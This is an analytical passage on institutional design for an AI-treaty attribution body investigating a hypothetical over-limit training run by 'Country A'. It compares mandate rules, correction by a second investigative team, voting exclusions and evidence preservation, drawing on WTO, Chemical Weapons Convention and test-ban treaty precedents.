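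| Design | How Country A could lawfully end the inquiry | Extra votes needed | Earliest end | Records in Country A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year mandate with vetoes | Veto the renewal | None | 3 months | It can delete them at once |
| Open-ended mandate | Win a repeal vote | 37, or fewer if others abstain | 3 months | It must keep them, but disputes the duty |
| Treaty-text power | Amend the treaty | 28, with nobody voting against | Probably after the report | It must keep them |
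| Review, continuing by default | Win a vote to end the mandate | 42 | 3 months | It must keep them |

If members repealed the mandate or ended it at a review, the duty to keep records would also end. Most of these numbers would be higher in a treaty with more members, but a veto would still take only one vote. Drafters could also put the review rule in the treaty text, which would remove Country A's legal argument against an open-ended mandate.

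### If the investigators are wrong

Now suppose the investigators blame Country A's government, but hackers working for a rival had stolen the company's account and ordered the run. The same protections that kept a sound inquiry going would also make a mistaken one hard to stop.

With a veto, Country A could close the body but could not correct the finding. The Council would need nine votes to withdraw the finding, and a permanent member that had accused Country A could veto the withdrawal. A wrongly accused country without a veto would need a permanent member's help, or seven of the 15 Council members withholding their support, even to prevent renewal. Letting every accused state stop its own case is also a very inefficient way to avoid mistakes, because if one finding in twenty is wrong, members lose nineteen sound findings for each wrong one they avoid.

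Under an open-ended mandate, the Conference could order a new examination by 40 votes to 20, but 21 governments that distrusted Country A could block it. With a treaty-text power, the Conference could improve the methods for later cases with 40 votes, without changing this finding. Under the review rule, closing the body would take 45 votes, and a mistake made just after a review could go unreviewed for nearly three years.

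The WTO shows what can happen when members cannot easily correct a body's decisions. Lamp (2025), in *Arrested norm development*, explains that WTO members can adopt their own interpretation of a trade rule by a three-quarters majority, but have never done so in 30 years. Andrew Stoler, a senior American negotiator, recalled that the United States wanted the provision to be unusable. Members seeking a correction could also expect others to demand concessions in return, even if the correction only restored the original bargain. The United States gave the Appellate Body's failings as its reason for blocking appointments. Lamp argues that these failings would have mattered much less if members had overruled the interpretations they disputed.

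His evidence concerns legal interpretation. Voting is even less suitable for deciding who controlled a stolen account, because governments would have to judge forensic evidence and many would side with their allies. A second team of investigators could correct a mistake without closing the body:

1. The first team sends its draft to the accused state. WTO panels do this with their interim reports. Under the test-ban treaty, a state has 48 hours to comment on a draft inspection report. Thirty days would be more realistic for complex computer records.
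2. If the accused state still objects, it can request a second team, with no members from the first team or from the countries in dispute. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), citizens of the disputing countries normally cannot serve on a panel. If the parties cannot agree on its members within 20 days, either can ask the Director-General to appoint them.
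3. The second team has 90 days to confirm, change or withdraw the finding. The Appellate Body had the same maximum for an appeal, but it could consider only questions of law, while this team would re-examine the facts.

A second examination would cost about €1.25 million at the original inquiry's rate of spending. The three-month delay is a bigger drawback, and a guilty government would have every reason to request it. The body could publish the first finding immediately and mark it as under review, so that other countries could take precautions. Except in an emergency, penalties should wait for the second team's finding, especially under a treaty that permits military strikes.

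### What existing treaties offer

Each of the supporting clauses below has a partial precedent, but no treaty in force combines them for an attribution body.

| Clause | Closest precedent | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation unless members end it | Chemical and nuclear test inspections | Protecting a whole mandate rather than one inspection |
| Reversed consensus | WTO panels and their reports | Using it for attribution findings |
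| No vote for the accused | The CWC vote on stopping an inspection | Covering every vote on the inquiry, including the final judgment |
| Completing open cases | Trade disputes that began before the WTO | Extending investigators' powers after their mandate expires |
| Preserving evidence | The test-ban treaty's data centre | Freezing records that private companies hold |

### Continuation and reversed consensus

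Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection only by a three-quarters vote, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The limited grounds are as useful as the high threshold. Under a similar rule, Country A would have to persuade 42 other members that the inquiry was improper, which would be hard when the suspected run was at three times the limit.

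The negotiators of the test-ban treaty argued at length over whether inspections should go ahead by default. According to FAS's *Article IV*, some wanted a "red-light" rule, under which an inspection would go ahead unless the Council stopped it. Others wanted a "green-light" rule that required a vote in favour. They compromised by requiring a vote in favour to start an inspection but not to continue it. Negotiators of an AI treaty could do the same, giving governments more control over opening an inquiry in return for less control over closing it.

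The test-ban inspectors can also recommend ending their own inspection, and it ends unless two thirds of the Council vote to continue it. This would be a useful safeguard in Country A's case, because investigators who discovered the stolen account could close the case against the government without waiting for a review.

These precedents show that governments have signed such clauses, but they provide little evidence of how well the clauses work, because both kinds of inspection remain largely untested.

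Reversed consensus has had much more use. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, a losing government could block a ruling. The European Economic Community admitted in 1988 that this made a government "both judge and jury in its own case", as Lamp recounts. Since 1995, members have had to establish a panel by the second meeting at which the request appears on the agenda, unless they all agree not to. They must adopt its report within 60 days of circulation unless a party appeals or they all agree to reject it. METI, Japan's trade ministry, notes that reversed consensus also applies to authorising retaliation. The WTO has 166 members, according to Van den Bossche's *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision Making*, and any one of them can block the rejection of a report.

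In Country A's case, reversed consensus would make the finding official unless all 60 members rejected it. That is too rigid, because even if 59 members accepted the evidence of a stolen account, the rival that had ordered the run could still get the finding adopted by refusing to reject it. Reversed consensus suits narrower steps, such as opening a case when routine monitoring detects a breach, or publishing a report. Delay does the most harm at these steps, and neither punishes anyone. Penalties should still require a vote in favour, and appointments would need separate protection, as the blocked appointments to the Appellate Body show.

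### Taking away the accused state's vote

The Chemical Weapons Convention bars both the accuser and the accused from voting on whether to stop a challenge inspection. But both have a right to take part when the Council later reviews whether anyone broke the treaty, and Article IX does not explicitly remove their votes, so an accused Council member could help decide its own case.

The test-ban treaty leaves some doubt about whether an accused state that sits on the Council can vote on its own case. The text published by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation, lets the accuser and the accused join the Council's discussions "without voting". That wording seems to include Council members, but FAS explains the provision as a way for states outside the Council to present their case, and a Council member could use that reading to claim that it keeps its vote. An AI treaty should state that a government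 under investigation cannot vote on the inquiry at any stage, whether or not it sits on the Council.

Barring the accused state from voting still leaves its allies free to vote. The rule would not have kept the JIM running, because its investigators had blamed Syria but Russia vetoed the renewal. Under the one-year mandate in the hypothetical case, Country A's ally could veto renewal in its place. Under the other designs, removing one vote out of 60 would make little difference.

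The rule also needs a council with enough members besides the United States and China to reach a decision that neither controls. On the two-member Executive Council that Scher and colleagues propose, excluding China from a case against China would leave the United States to decide alone, and China would decide alone in a case against the United States. Neither government is likely to sign a treaty that allows this.

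### Finishing cases after a mandate expires

When the WTO's rules took effect, disputes begun under the earlier system continued under its rules. This is only a limited precedent, because it kept cases going during a change between two agreed systems rather than keeping a body at work after its members had failed to renew it.

An AI treaty with a renewable mandate could let investigators finish any case they had opened at least 30 days before expiry, with the same access and funding, for up to 12 months. Country A's veto would then prevent new cases, but the report on its own case would still appear three months after the mandate expired, at a cost of about €1.25 million. The 30-day condition would stop investigators from opening many cases on the last day to extend their employment.

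Country A would next try to delay the inquiry beyond the 12 months, so the time limit should pause while it refuses access. WTO rules contain a similar protection. A panel's authority lapses if it suspends work for more than 12 months, but only the complaining state can request the suspension, so the accused state cannot use it to end the panel's authority. Investigators also need a deadline. WTO panels normally have six months to report, with a limit of nine.

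Governments that insist on an expiry date might accept this clause, since it lets them stop future investigations and they would know which cases were still open when they voted. A government that already expected an unfavourable finding would probably reject it.

### Keeping the evidence

The test-ban treaty's data centre stores all the monitoring data it receives, so the treaty organisation has the evidence before anyone makes an accusation. An AI body could copy the routine storage but not the members' open access to the data, because training code and saved models could help another country build the systems the treaty bans.

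Under the draft treaty in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), operators of declared training runs above 10^22 operations must report their code, data and estimated computing. The treaty's technical staff can inspect the data at a secure site and may request model data at set points during training. These rules would produce good records of declared runs, but Country A's run exceeded the limit, so its operator would not have declared it accurately.

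A new clause could cover undeclared runs in two stages. First, every large data centre would send the body a daily cryptographic fingerprint of its logs, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the logs' contents, but investigators can use it later to check for alterations. It cannot restore a deleted log or show that a log was accurate when the operator created it.

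Second, opening an inquiry would trigger a freeze, giving the operator 24 hours to make a sealed copy of the relevant logs, account records and saved models. A custodian in a third country would store the copy, and investigators would need an independent judge's permission to open it. 24 hours may be too long, since an operator can delete files in minutes. The clause should therefore treat unexplained gaps after the freeze as a separate violation, which investigators could establish without proving what the missing files contained.

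The duty to preserve evidence should also outlast the mandate, for example by five years. Country A could still veto the renewal, but it could no longer lawfully delete the records the next day, and the sealed copy would remain available to any successor.
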